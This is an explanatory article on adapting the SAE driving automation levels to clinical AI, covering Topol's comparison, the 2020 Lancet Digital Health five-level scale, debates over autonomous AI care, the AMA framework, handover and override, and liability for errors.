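# Levels of autonomy for clinical AI modelled on the driving automation scale

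## The driving automation levels and the steps of a clinical decision

An autonomy scale is an ordered set of numbered levels that describe how much of a task an AI system does and how much a person does. The best-known example is J3016, a driving automation standard first issued in January 2014 by SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle industries. It defines six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). From 2019 on, several medical authors adapted these levels to AI that helps diagnose and treat patients. How well the levels suit medicine depends on what they mean in driving, which is narrower than their popular use suggests.

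The current edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), appeared in September 2026. Its scope statement gives each level a plainer descriptor. Level 3, once "conditional driving automation", is now described as automated driving under defined conditions in which a person has to drive after an alert or an obvious malfunction. SAE adds that these descriptors are not the definitions, though they divide the work between person and machine along the same lines as before. The previous edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), was in force for most of the years in which medical authors were borrowing from J3016, so its definitions are the natural ones to compare their scales with.

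### The driving task and the six levels

J3016 starts from the dynamic driving task, which is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. The task includes steering, accelerating, braking, planning manoeuvres, signalling, monitoring the surroundings and responding to objects and events. SAE groups the last two as "object and event detection and response". Monitoring covers detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response, while responding means carrying out that response, such as braking for a pedestrian. The task excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel.

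Fallback is the response, by a person or the system, when the automated system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. A person who performs the fallback either resumes driving or brings the vehicle to a stable stop, while a system that performs it must bring the vehicle to a stable stop by itself. SAE treats driving and fallback as separate abilities because a system may manage all ordinary driving and still need a person when something breaks.

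The operating domain (SAE's full term is "operational design domain") is the conditions the makers designed the system for. These can include road types, weather, speed, time of day and geography. One of SAE's examples is a truck that collects parts from a fenced-off sea port and takes them to a distribution centre 30 miles away, using set roads and driving only in the daytime. In medicine, the counterpart is the task, the patients and the setting.

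With these terms in place, SAE International divides the work as follows in the 2021 edition.

| Level | Steering and speed | Monitoring the road and responding | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
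| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A car with automatic emergency braking is still at Level 0, which means no driving automation, because the brake intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. Lane-departure warnings do not count as driving automation either. At Level 1 the system takes over either steering or speed on a sustained basis, as adaptive cruise control does when it keeps a set gap to the car in front while the driver steers. At Level 2 it takes over both. At these two levels the system can detect and respond to some events but cannot recognise others, so the driver has to supervise it and handle what it misses.

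A Level 3 feature might do all the driving in freeway traffic jams. If it reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, it alerts the person in the driver's seat, who takes over and steers around the wreck. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert to give that person time. If a Level 4 vehicle limited to a city centre has a failure there, it switches on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help. Level 5 removes the limits on the operating domain, so the system can drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could. It may still be unable to drive on a flooded road or in a white-out snowstorm, in which case it pulls over and waits.

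### Who monitors, and who provides the fallback

Levels 2 and 3 are easy to confuse from outside the car, since a vehicle at either level may be steering and braking by itself. The difference is in the person's job. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, sums up Levels 0 to 2 as "You drive, you monitor". According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout that reproduces SAE's consumer chart, a person using a Level 2 feature is driving even with both feet off the pedals, while a person using a Level 3 feature is not driving, even in the driver's seat. An early summary chart, SAE International's *Automated driving*, gave monitoring its own column beside steering and fallback.

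The person at Level 3 still has a lighter duty, which SAE calls receptivity. SAE compares it to hearing a fire alarm, which people can react to without having been watching it. The Level 3 user must notice an alert or a tyre blowing out, but need not watch the road in between.

The fallback passes from the person to the system between Levels 3 and 4. Some Level 3 features can pull over by themselves when there is a clear shoulder, but they are not Level 4 because they cannot do it every time the need arises, and a person has to cover the rest. A Level 4 vehicle does not need a person as a fallback. If the freeway ends while the passenger is asleep, the vehicle brings itself to a safe stop. Engineers as well as the public have evidently had trouble with this boundary, since SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists its clarification first among that year's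 changes.

The person who is supposed to take over can also fail to respond to a Level 3 alert. Some vehicles then stop in their lane and turn on the hazard lights, but SAE classes this as a function of the vehicle and leaves it outside the taxonomy. A vehicle's level therefore does not determine what happens when the person fails to take over.

### What a level does not tell

Level 5 permits human driving, although people often think it doesn't. Under J3016, a Level 5 vehicle can have ordinary controls, and its owner can choose at any time to drive it by hand. In the 2026 descriptor, human driving is likewise "not needed" rather than forbidden. Makers may leave out the steering wheel at either Level 4 or Level 5.

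The manufacturer assigns a level according to what it designed the feature to do. The other common misreading treats the level as a grade for quality or safety. According to SAE International, no test or set of tests could conclusively verify a level, and poor performance does not automatically change it. A Level 5 feature remains Level 5 if it encounters one road it cannot drive, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still, by definition, the person responsible for the fallback. A Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. SAE also rejects fractions such as "Level 2.5" and any suggestion that Level 4 is better than Level 3.

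Ranking features by level would be misleading because the level doesn't account for the operating domain. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic on open roads in bad weather is much harder to engineer, yet it has the lower number. A useful description of a feature therefore includes both its level and its operating domain, and the same should hold for medical AI. Reading one kind of scan in healthy adults is a very different task from managing any patient who walks in, even if the clinician's role is identical in both.

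The 2026 edition of J3016 states that it is not a safety standard. In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), Philip Koopman, who works on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that a vehicle at either level could be safe, but was unlikely to be if it did only the minimum J3016 describes. The same caution applies to a hospital that buys a "Level 4" product. Its staff could learn from the level what the maker intends them to do, but not how often the product is wrong.

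### The steps of a clinical decision

Medicine needs its own list of tasks before anyone can say who does each one. Suppose a woman comes to a clinic with a sore throat.

1. Data gathering: a nurse asks about fever and cough, looks at her tonsils and takes a swab.
2. Interpretation: a doctor puts the findings together and concludes that she has a streptococcal infection and not a viral cold.
3. Recommendation: the doctor proposes a course of penicillin.
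4. Sign-off: the doctor signs the prescription. Sign-off is the final approval without which a clinical decision does not take effect.

Some scales include a fifth step, carrying out the decision. In this case, a pharmacist dispenses the penicillin and the patient takes it. This step matters most where a machine could act on the patient directly, for instance by changing an infusion rate.

In an ordinary visit, one doctor may interpret the findings, recommend a course of action and sign off on it within a few seconds, without noticing that these are separate steps. AI makes the separation visible because a clinic can give one step to software and keep the next for a person. Scales that divide work between people and machines are older than J3016. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of human and computer control for remotely operated undersea vehicles. In 2000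 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens applied such levels separately to four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), so that one system could have a high level at one stage and a low level at another.

The steps of a clinical decision match the driving task only partly. Gathering and interpreting data resemble monitoring the road, and carrying out a treatment resembles steering, but the dynamic driving task has no equivalent of sign-off, where a person approves each action before it happens. A Level 2 driver corrects a system that is already acting, whereas a doctor can refuse a prescription before the patient takes the drug. Medicine therefore has a distinction that J3016 lacks, between assistive AI, whose output a clinician must judge before anyone acts on it, and autonomous AI, whose output takes effect without a clinician judging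 it first. SAE avoids the word "autonomous", partly because some people use it only for Level 5 and others for every level.

The driving and clinical tasks also differ in what they include. SAE leaves the choice of destination to the traveller, even at Level 5. A treatment recommendation often includes the equivalent choice of what goal to pursue. Whether to treat the woman with the sore throat depends partly on what she wants, and she may prefer to wait a few days and see. An AI that both makes the recommendation and signs it off has taken over a choice that a person still makes at Level 5.

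The bottom of the scale also fits awkwardly. Clinical decision support, a familiar form of medical software, gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice, such as an alert that two drugs interact badly. The closest equivalent to such an alert in a car is the lane-departure warning, which J3016 does not count as driving automation. A medical scale that places these alerts above level zero therefore departs from J3016.

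### Handover and override

A decision can pass from the AI to a clinician in two ways. In a handover, the AI or a preset rule triggers the decision's return to a clinician. (Hospital staff also use "handover" for passing patients from one shift to the next.) In an override, a clinician rejects, changes or stops what the AI has decided or is doing.

Suppose a clinic lets an AI prescribe for sore throats by itself, with a preset rule that sends any patient who cannot swallow to a doctor. When that rule applies, the transfer to the doctor is called a handover. If a doctor later reviews the day's prescriptions, recognises the name of a patient who is allergic to penicillin, and cancels the order, that is an override. No preset rule could have caught the allergy, because it was missing from the AI's records.

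Handover works only for problems that the AI or its rules can detect, while override works only if a clinician is looking or has some reason to look. J3016 provides for both at Level 3. The system hands over by issuing a "request to intervene", and it must also give up the driving as soon as the user asks. SAE International explains that the vehicle may have a fault that the system is not monitoring, such as a broken suspension part, and the user may be the only one to feel it.

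At Levels 4 and 5 the user has less power to take over. The system may delay giving up control in a tight curve, or until the vehicle has left a convoy so closely spaced that a human driver might not react fast enough. Some vehicles give passengers only an emergency stop. A medical scale that allows override at its upper levels would likewise have to specify whether the AI stops at once or first brings the patient to a safe state, since halting an infusion halfway can itself cause harm.

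An alert means different things at different levels. A Level 4 car may tell its passenger that the freeway is about to end and that someone should take over driving to continue the trip. SAE does not count this as a request to intervene, because the car will stop safely if the passenger ignores it. At Level 3, safety may depend on whether the person responds to the alert. A message asking a doctor to review a patient could be either kind, and the doctor could not tell which from the wording alone.

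## Topol's 2019 comparison and the claim that medicine will stop at Level 3

Eran Rubens, then chief technology officer for enterprise imaging at Philips Healthcare, was an early advocate of adapting J3016 to medicine. In *Self-driving doctors?*, Rubens (2017) suggested clinical counterparts to two parts of the standard. "Driving modes", the conditions in which a feature may operate, would become restrictions to certain types of exam, patient conditions or interventions. Driver supervision would become the kind of review and approval the user gives. He added two considerations that the driving levels leave out: whether the AI could explain its reasoning to the person supervising it, and how the automation could affect the patient, since sorting patients by risk is very different from prescribing treatment.

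Rubens did not define any levels, though he thought a standard set might allow different regulatory paths. His mapping also does not specify how much the user has to check. A hospital could ask users to approve every report or only to look at the ones the software flags, and "review and approval" covers both.

Rubens took his hardest question from Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota Research Institute. Earlier that year, Pratt had asked an audience whether they would accept a self-driving car as safe as a human driver, then one twice as safe, and finally how safe was safe enough. Rubens thought the same question applied to medicine, because people accept that humans make mistakes but have little tolerance for machines that do. He also worried that a few good experiences with AI might make doctors too trusting, like the driver in a fatal Tesla crash who had ignored the car's warnings to keep his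 hands on the wheel.

### Topol's figure and his prediction

Two years later Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, compared the six driving levels with medicine in a figure in "High-performance medicine", his 2019 review of medical AI in *Nature Medicine*. The figure doesn't define what a medical system would have to do to reach each level, so it is a comparison rather than an autonomy scale. For example, a reader would have to guess the level of an AI that drafts radiology reports for a doctor to sign.

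Topol used the driving automation scale to predict that medicine would be unlikely to get past Level 3, conditional automation. He made an exception for routine matters of minimal risk, which he was willing to leave to machines.

Topol makes the fuller argument in *Deep Medicine* (2019), a book for general readers, where he calls the parallel with self-driving cars one of the most important comparisons he makes. He thought cars might reach Level 4 in ideal traffic and weather. In medicine, he expected Level 2 to help doctors and patients greatly, and Level 3 to become achievable over time for "some people with certain conditions", with humans as the backup for an algorithm's diagnoses and treatment recommendations. He did not think people would ever accept a lack of human oversight "across all conditions, all the time".

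### Where the comparison departs from J3016

The 2019 paper describes Level 4 inconsistently. The caption says it has human backup in very limited conditions, while the graphic shows no need for human backup. The graphic matches J3016, in which a Level 4 system operates only within a limited domain but needs no human backup there. The caption seems to apply the limit to the backup instead of the domain.

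This slip matters because fallback is what separates Level 3 from Level 4, and Topol expected medicine to stop between the two. For example, an AI might diagnose children's ear infections in a pharmacy, with a doctor on call for the cases it cannot settle. By analogy with J3016, it is at Level 3 if the child's safety depends on the doctor answering, and at Level 4 if it can always do something safe by itself, such as withholding a diagnosis and sending the child to a clinic. Under the caption's wording, the version that depends on the doctor might also count as Level 4, so it is unclear from the caption whether Topol expected to see such a product or thought it was out of reach.

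His use of "oversight" is also a problem. In J3016, the Level 2 driver has to watch all the time, but the Level 3 user does not. If patients will always insist on constant oversight, medicine stops at Level 2. In the same passage, though, Topol describes Level 3 in terms of backup. If patients insist only on that, an AI could diagnose and treat them for weeks without a doctor looking at any of them, as long as it never needed help, and I doubt many readers would take "human oversight" to mean that.

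### Medicine as a whole, or one task at a time

Topol's Level 3 limit applies to "medicine as a whole". In the same passage of *Deep Medicine*, he allows that an algorithm might accurately diagnose a skin lesion or an ear infection. He made the same distinction in TIME magazine, in *Cardiologist Eric Topol on How AI Can Bring Humanity Back to Medicine* (Park, 2019). Asked whether an AI doctor would ever take care of all our medical needs, he said that AI "will always need human backup", then added that a machine could diagnose a skin rash autonomously. He said doctors shouldn't handle what machines do better and should work on serious conditions such as cancer.

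In J3016's terms, "across all conditions, all the time" describes Level 5, so someone can reject that for medicine and still accept Level 4. An AI that diagnoses rashes and never needs a doctor to step in would be at Level 4 in a very narrow domain, like an airport shuttle on an enclosed track. Topol's own example therefore contradicts the claim that AI will stop at Level 3 on single tasks. The claim is much more plausible for medicine as a whole, but there it amounts to saying that medicine will not reach Level 5.

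J3016 assigns levels to particular features and has no level for driving in general, so a single level for medicine fits the scale poorly. It might be better to predict, without naming a level, that a human clinician will remain accountable for each patient's care, whichever tasks machines perform.

Newer AI systems also do well at single tasks without being able to do a doctor's whole job. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a journal article that argues for AI "teammates" rather than AI doctors, reports that ChestLink, a commercial system, has 99.9% sensitivity in chest X-ray screening. It also says that Google's AMIE, a conversational system that outperformed primary care physicians in diagnostic dialogue, still cannot practise medicine.

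### Topol's position in 2026

Topol (2026) does not use the driving levels in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, an essay in the journal *Daedalus*. He expects the next step in medical imaging to be a fully automated first review, with the AI writing a comprehensive report for supervising physicians to review. His example is EchoPrime, a model that learned to interpret heart ultrasound from more than twelve million videos paired with reports. If the physicians judge each report before anyone acts on it, this is assistive AI, no matter how much of the reading the software does.

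He defends supervision while acknowledging that doctors make serious errors, citing an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable nearly 800,000 Americans a year. He also cites a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in which radiologists using AI detected about 30% more breast cancers than radiologists without it. The trial result doesn't show how the AI would have performed alone.

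Topol is more guarded about large language models. He writes that they "lack readiness for broad medical use", and he worries about errors when patients use generative AI directly with too little oversight from clinicians. He adds that nobody yet has objective data on whether such use does more good than harm. Yet he describes without alarm how patients already classify rashes with an app or get screened for diabetic eye disease at a grocery store, which fits his earlier exception for routine matters.

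The technology has since moved towards the work he had reserved for people. In a June newsletter post, *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, Topol (2026) discussed two new systems reported in *Nature* that went beyond help with diagnosis to end-to-end care plans, a development he wrote had been "just a matter of time".

### The case for AI alone

Bob Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, published *A Giant Leap*, a book on medical AI, in 2026. He is cautiously optimistic and calls the rapid rise of AI in health care "the greatest experiment in the history of medicine" in Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026). He does not think AI has to be perfect, according to KFF's *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn*. He expects the best care to come from physicians with AI, and care from AI alone to be medicine's "economy class".

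Topol thought that people would not tolerate going without human oversight, which would keep medicine at Level 3. Wachter instead expects some patients to get care from AI alone, and expects that care to be the lower tier.

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues reversed Wachter's ranking in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026). They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks: eliciting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI alone to do better at these tasks than physicians, with or without AI. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) gives the results of several studies they rely on.

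| AI system | Test | AI result | Physicians' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AMIE | Eliciting complaints in 159 simulated patient exams | 97% favourable ratings | 50% favourable ratings |
| OpenAI's o3 | Putting the correct final diagnosis first in complex cases | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of a 302-case subset |
| Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator | Diagnosing 56 difficult cases on a limited budget | About four times as many correct diagnoses, at 19.1% lower cost per case | Comparison group |
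| A voice-based insulin adviser (2023) | Median time to the best dose in type 2 diabetes | 15 days | More than 56 days |

The physicians compared with Microsoft's system worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which is not how doctors approach a difficult case. Topol discusses what appears to be the same AMIE experiment in his essay and warns that it does not represent real-world practice. The insulin study is better evidence about care because it was a randomised trial in patients, but it covered only one drug and one recurring decision. It supports autonomy in a narrow operating domain and provides little evidence about the other four tasks.

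Emanuel and colleagues also argue in JAMA that a supervising doctor may make things worse. The main evidence, as described in Medical Economics, is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Pairing humans with AI improved the results where humans alone had outperformed the AI, but where the AI had been better, the pair did worse than the AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues blame this partly on experts' tendency to distrust algorithms and overrule them even when they know the algorithm is more accurate. They also expect doctors to lose skill as they come to rely on AI.

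In an interview with Southwick (2026), published as *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Emanuel explained that a doctor correcting an AI that is right 99.9% of the time can also introduce errors. In an invented example, an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 999 right. A doctor catches the one mistake but wrongly overturns 0.5% of the correct decisions, so patients end up with about five errors instead of one. If the AI gets only 800 right, and the doctor catches half of the 200 mistakes while overturning the same share of correct decisions, errors fall from 200 to 104. The value of the check therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong, how often doctors overrule correct decisions, and which errors they catch, since preventing one fatal overdose could be worth introducing five minor mistakes.

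This evidence applies most directly to doctors who double-check the AI's work. In Topol's Level 3, the doctor acts only after a handover, so the harm from routine double-checking does not show that this kind of backup would do harm.

Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, that physicians matched or beat the AI in a few recent studies, including on cases with atypical features, and that language models remain unpredictable under adversarial testing. Two of the four authors, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

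Southwick quotes Topol's response that the claim "remains unproven" because the studies did not test real-world medicine. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objected that improving a measurable step of care often does not benefit patients. He pointed to a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI tool improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The tool assisted clinicians, so the trial did not test how AI would perform alone, but it does show why a high score for history-taking or diagnosis is weak evidence about patients' health.

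The JAMA forecast is also narrower than its title suggests. Emanuel and colleagues expect autonomous AI to be ready for cognitive tasks in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030", but accept that surgery, childbirth and colonoscopy will still need people. That is closer to many Level 4 systems than to a single Level 5 system. They disagree with Topol largely over how much his exception for minimal-risk matters can cover. He had named cancer diagnosis as work for doctors, while they include breast cancer among the chronic diseases that AI already manages better.

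Emanuel told Southwick that people are "a little more forgiving of death by human than death by machine", and Rubens had written something similar in 2017. If Emanuel is right, the public's lower tolerance for deaths caused by machines could also hold back autonomous AI, even after trials show that it is safer.

### The physicians' framework

In the same month, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework, with support from the non-profit Digital Medicine Society, on what physicians should keep doing as AI improves. *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) assumes that individual tasks will change but physicians' responsibilities will remain. It lists five responsibilities: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and advancing the profession.

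The framework contains no autonomy levels. Under clinical judgment, the AMA keeps physicians responsible for weighing risks and making decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances and goals. It also expects them to intervene when technology fails an individual patient, which is in effect a duty to override. But the AMA does not say whether a physician must sign off on every decision, and it leaves physicians to help determine where human oversight remains essential. The framework therefore does not tell a hospital whether an AI may renew a prescription by itself.

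The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, was firmer in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, insisting that physicians "have to be in the loop". When the reporter raised the JAMA essay, he questioned whether simply performing a diagnostic test is practising medicine. That reply protects the physician's role by narrowing what counts as medicine. Under that definition, an AI could take over one test after another without practising medicine, and the dispute would again be about which tasks a doctor has to keep.

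The organisers had hoped to get closer to an answer. According to the Digital Medicine Society's (2026) agenda, a working session in May was meant to identify physicians' "non-delegable responsibilities" and the boundaries of their role. The published framework instead calls the responsibilities "enduring", and the AMA's *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine* leaves detailed approaches to implementation for later work.

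## The five levels proposed in The Lancet Digital Health in 2020

Danielle Bitterman, Hugo Aerts and Raymond Mak, of Harvard's Artificial Intelligence in Medicine programme, went further than Topol and turned the driving levels into a medical scale. They published it in *Approaching autonomy in medical artificial intelligence* (2020), a Comment (a short opinion piece) in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They thought clinicians would probably work with many narrow systems, each automated to a different degree, rather than be replaced by AI. They wrote that most people agreed the degree of automation mattered for risk, but that it was still poorly defined.

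### Why two categories were too few

People usually classed medical AI as either assistive or autonomous. Bitterman, Aerts and Mak accepted that this split was useful, especially for deciding who is liable for an error and how to pay for a service that includes AI. They objected that it hides a range of autonomy within each group, and that this range matters to patients.

Two products clearly show the split between assistive and autonomous software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised both in 2018. *Augmented Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*, a 2019 report by the American Medical Association's board, describes them. Viz.AI Contact analyses CT scans of the brain and texts a specialist if it suspects a blocked large vessel. It is assistive because another clinician reviews the scan in the usual way at the same time, and the specialist still looks at the images. IDx-DR checks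 photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. It tells a primary care practice either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in 12 months, and no specialist interprets the images first. It was the first product the FDA designated autonomous, but the agency did not identify the criteria it had used.

A hospital might start using an alert like Viz.AI Contact to decide which scans a doctor reads that night and which can wait until morning. The software would still be assistive, because a doctor would still judge every scan. But a scan with a stroke it missed would now wait all night, whereas before, the usual review would have gone ahead regardless of the alert. The autonomous group is just as broad. It includes IDx-DR, which answers one question about one organ, and would also include an AI that diagnosed and treated everyone who came into an emergency department.

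Bitterman, Aerts and Mak wanted a finer scale to inform regulation and clinical evaluation, as they explain in *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a summary on their programme's website. They kept the two groups and proposed levels within them.

### What determines a system's level

The level depends partly on who is responsible for monitoring and responding to medical events, such as a fall in blood pressure or a new shadow on a scan. The driving counterpart is J3016's object and event detection and response. A driver who sees a pedestrian also brakes, but hospitals often divide the work. For example, an AI might monitor a patient's heart rhythm and call a nurse, who gives the treatment. The Comment lists monitoring and response as a single item, so it is unclear how to classify an AI that only monitors.

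The level also depends on which backup decision-maker is expected and available. This resembles fallback in J3016, except that "available" may describe the hospital as well as the product. A developer may expect a cardiologist to be on call, while a rural hospital has none after 6 p.m. Under J3016, that would not change the level. If actual availability counts, the same product could have different levels in two hospitals. But Bitterman, Aerts and Mak also link autonomy to the developer's intended use of the algorithm, which suggests a level fixed by design. They do not say which reading they prefer.

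The last consideration is how specific the medical domain, health system and population are, which together make up the operating domain. The health system matters because the same output can be safe in one system and useless in another. For example, IDx-DR's advice to see an eye specialist only helps patients who can get an appointment.

The criteria of monitoring, backup and domain don't separate the steps of a clinical decision. An AI that only interprets a scan could get the same answers on all three as one that also recommends surgery. The five levels also don't specify who signs off, although sign-off is what divides assistive from autonomous AI.

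### Levels 1 to 5

The Comment sets out the levels in a figure, and its text discusses only some of them. *When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022) names all five. The table combines those names with what Bitterman, Aerts and Mak write about the levels in the Comment's text.

| Level | Name | What the Comment's text states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data presentation | Tests on existing data are not enough; the system needs a supervised pilot |
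| 2 | Clinical decision support | Nothing specific to this level |
| 3 | Conditional automation | A clinician is the backup, and liability depends on whether the AI or the clinician caused the error |
| 4 | High automation | Nothing specific to this level |
| 5 | Full automation | The system works autonomously in any medical setting; unlikely to be safely achieved in the near term |

It is unclear from the text who monitors and responds at Levels 1 to 4, who the backup is at any level except 3, or how narrow the domain must be below Level 5. J3016 can't reliably fill these gaps because the two scales differ at their lowest levels.

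The medical scale shares only the names of its top three levels with J3016, though Verdicchio and Perin describe it as the same scheme that applies to vehicles. At Levels 1 and 2 of J3016 the system steers or brakes, while medical software at those levels only presents data or gives advice, which is closer to a lane-departure warning, at Level 0 of J3016. The medical scale has no Level 0, so a clinic without AI has no number. J3016 has six levels, but Bitterman, Aerts and Mak write that the US Department of Transportation recognises five, from no automation to full automation.

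The mismatch could mislead readers who know the driving levels. A Level 2 driver has the demanding job of supervising the car, which keeps moving and may hit something if the driver stops paying attention. Level 2 clinical software is an optional aid, and a doctor who ignores it just goes without its advice.

The name of Level 5, "full automation", has already caused confusion. Wellnhofer (2022), in *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, put IDx-DR at the most advanced level of autonomy. Level 5 in the Comment requires a system to work in any medical setting. IDx-DR works without a physician, but it looks only for diabetic retinopathy, and only in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with it, so it falls well short of Level 5.

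It is harder to say whether IDx-DR belongs at Level 3 or Level 4. It gives a result only if the photographs are good enough. When they aren't, someone at the practice has to retake them or refer the patient. By analogy with driving, IDx-DR is at Level 3 if a patient could come to harm when the staff do neither, and at Level 4 if withholding the result is safe in itself.

### Testing before and after release

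Bitterman, Aerts and Mak wanted every model to undergo preclinical tests, including tests on outside data representative of its intended patients. They did not think this was enough even at Level 1, because such tests often take place under ideal conditions, whereas clinics have different software and hardware, and users who vary a great deal. For example, a display could show correct kidney results but put the newest on the left, where staff expect the oldest. A doctor might then mistake a recovery for a decline, and checking the numbers would not reveal the problem.

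They therefore asked that any system at least go through a closely supervised pilot in the clinic. Clinicians would oversee it and could serve as the backup, together with data scientists who understood the algorithm's limits. The pilot would also be a chance to train users and improve the interface in response to their complaints.

Under the 2020 proposal, an algorithm meant to work autonomously should first pass safety testing as an assistive tool, because many of these algorithms reach their answers in ways nobody can see, and because an algorithm that works on one group of patients may fail on another. ChestLink, the chest X-ray system, followed much the same route in Europe. According to the company statement that Wellnhofer quotes, it had run under supervision at several pilot sites for more than a year before certification and had processed over 500,000 X-rays. At each new hospital,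 past images are first audited to find out which studies the software can safely take over. Radiologists and the company's medical staff then check its reports for a time before it reports by itself.

A supervised period like this can show how often the AI is wrong. It is a weaker test of handover, because clinicians who read every report will notice mistakes whether or not the AI alerts them. A Level 3 system relies on those alerts, so it could do well as an assistive tool and still fail in use because it did not flag the cases it should have handed over. To check for this, the hospital could record during the pilot which of the AI's errors came with an alert and which a clinician found unprompted.

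Bitterman, Aerts and Mak also wanted ethical development to include outcome-based tests of safety, efficacy and equity. According to the American Medical Association, the trial that the FDA required for IDx-DR had the same three endpoints. The association took equity to mean that the AI works for every subgroup of the intended patients. Bitterman and colleagues suggested that diagnostic systems should also have a "diagnosability" endpoint, meaning the share of patients who get a usable result. Without it, a system could look equally accurate in two groups even if it returned no result for a third of the people in one of them.

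Testing would continue after release, particularly for autonomous systems, with quality control and performance monitoring. The AI systems the FDA had authorised by 2019 were "locked", so they did not learn from new patients. The association's board pointed out that a locked model can still get worse if its input data change significantly, as they might when a hospital buys a new scanner.

Some of the advice concerns clinicians. The authors thought AI might improve their independent performance by training them, or weaken it through lack of practice and reduced attention. If AI came to handle important areas of care routinely, staff might need simulation training in system failures, much as pilots rehearse engine failures. Where clinicians were less engaged but still had a role, built-in alerts could keep them aware of what was happening. (Later evidence on alerts and loss of skill bears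 on how well this would work.)

Engagement alerts differ from requests to intervene in J3016 because they go out when nothing is wrong, to keep the clinician's attention on the patient. A Level 3 driver does not have to watch the road, so if Level 3 in medicine included engagement alerts, the clinician would have to pay more attention than the name "Level 3" suggests.

Bitterman, Aerts and Mak doubted that Level 5 was near because developers would have to repeat clinical evaluation for each new medical domain and population. A system meant to work in any setting would need evidence from an enormous number of settings. Topol had ruled out Level 5 because he thought people would not accept it. The Comment's objection is about evidence, and it would apply even to an AI that was good at everything, because hospitals would still lack trials of it in some populations, such as premature babies.

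### Who is liable for an error

Under the Comment's proposal, the clinician is liable when using assistive AI because the clinician makes the final judgement. For autonomous AI, the Comment cites the American Medical Association's recommendation that the developer should be liable. At Level 3, the Comment divides liability according to who caused the error.

A Level 3 system could, for example, adjust the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for stable patients. Under a preset rule, it would pass the decision to a clinician whenever a patient started another drug that interacts with warfarin.

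In one case, the AI misreads a normal blood test as showing that the blood clots too easily. It raises the dose, and the patient bleeds. The AI does not hand the decision over, and no clinician is involved. Because the AI causes the error directly, liability falls on the developer.

In another case, the patient starts an antibiotic that strengthens the effect of warfarin. The rule works, and the AI hands over to the clinician with the correct blood results and a clear warning. The clinician mistakes the antibiotic for one that doesn't affect warfarin and leaves the warfarin dose unchanged. The patient bleeds here too, but the clinician is liable because they made the error after taking over as the backup.

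Cases between these two are more difficult. The AI might hand over a day late, or with a summary that omits the antibiotic, and the clinician might then make a decision that is reasonable on the information given but causes harm because the handover was faulty. Or the clinician might never answer the alert, in which case the harm does not come from an error made after taking over. J3016 has the same gap. A hospital that bought a Level 3 system would need to settle in advance how quickly clinicians must answer and what the AI does in the meantime.

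The American Medical Association's policy, *Augmented intelligence in health care* (2019), is more detailed than the Comment's one-sentence summary. It states that liability should rest with whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and to prevent or reduce harm. Developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment must accept liability "arising directly from system failure or misdiagnosis". They should also carry insurance and include this liability in their agreements with users. The meaning of "directly" could be disputed in the same middle cases.

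The policy also departs from the rule that clinicians answer for assistive AI. An organisation that requires the use of an AI system must bear all applicable liability if the requirement prevents anyone from reducing the harm. In its reasoning, the American Medical Association board applied this to required systems "whether fully autonomous or assistive". The association would therefore support a doctor who blamed her hospital for forcing her to use a faulty assistive tool, whereas the Comment's rule would make her liable.

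This policy comes from a physicians' organisation and does not bind courts. Physicians also have an obvious interest in it. In a 2016 survey by the association, liability was the issue physicians most wanted resolved before they adopted digital tools, apart from evidence that the tools worked. But at least one developer agreed with them. The physician who developed IDx-DR told a Federal Trade Commission hearing in 2018 that companies with autonomous AI in clinical use must assume medical liability.

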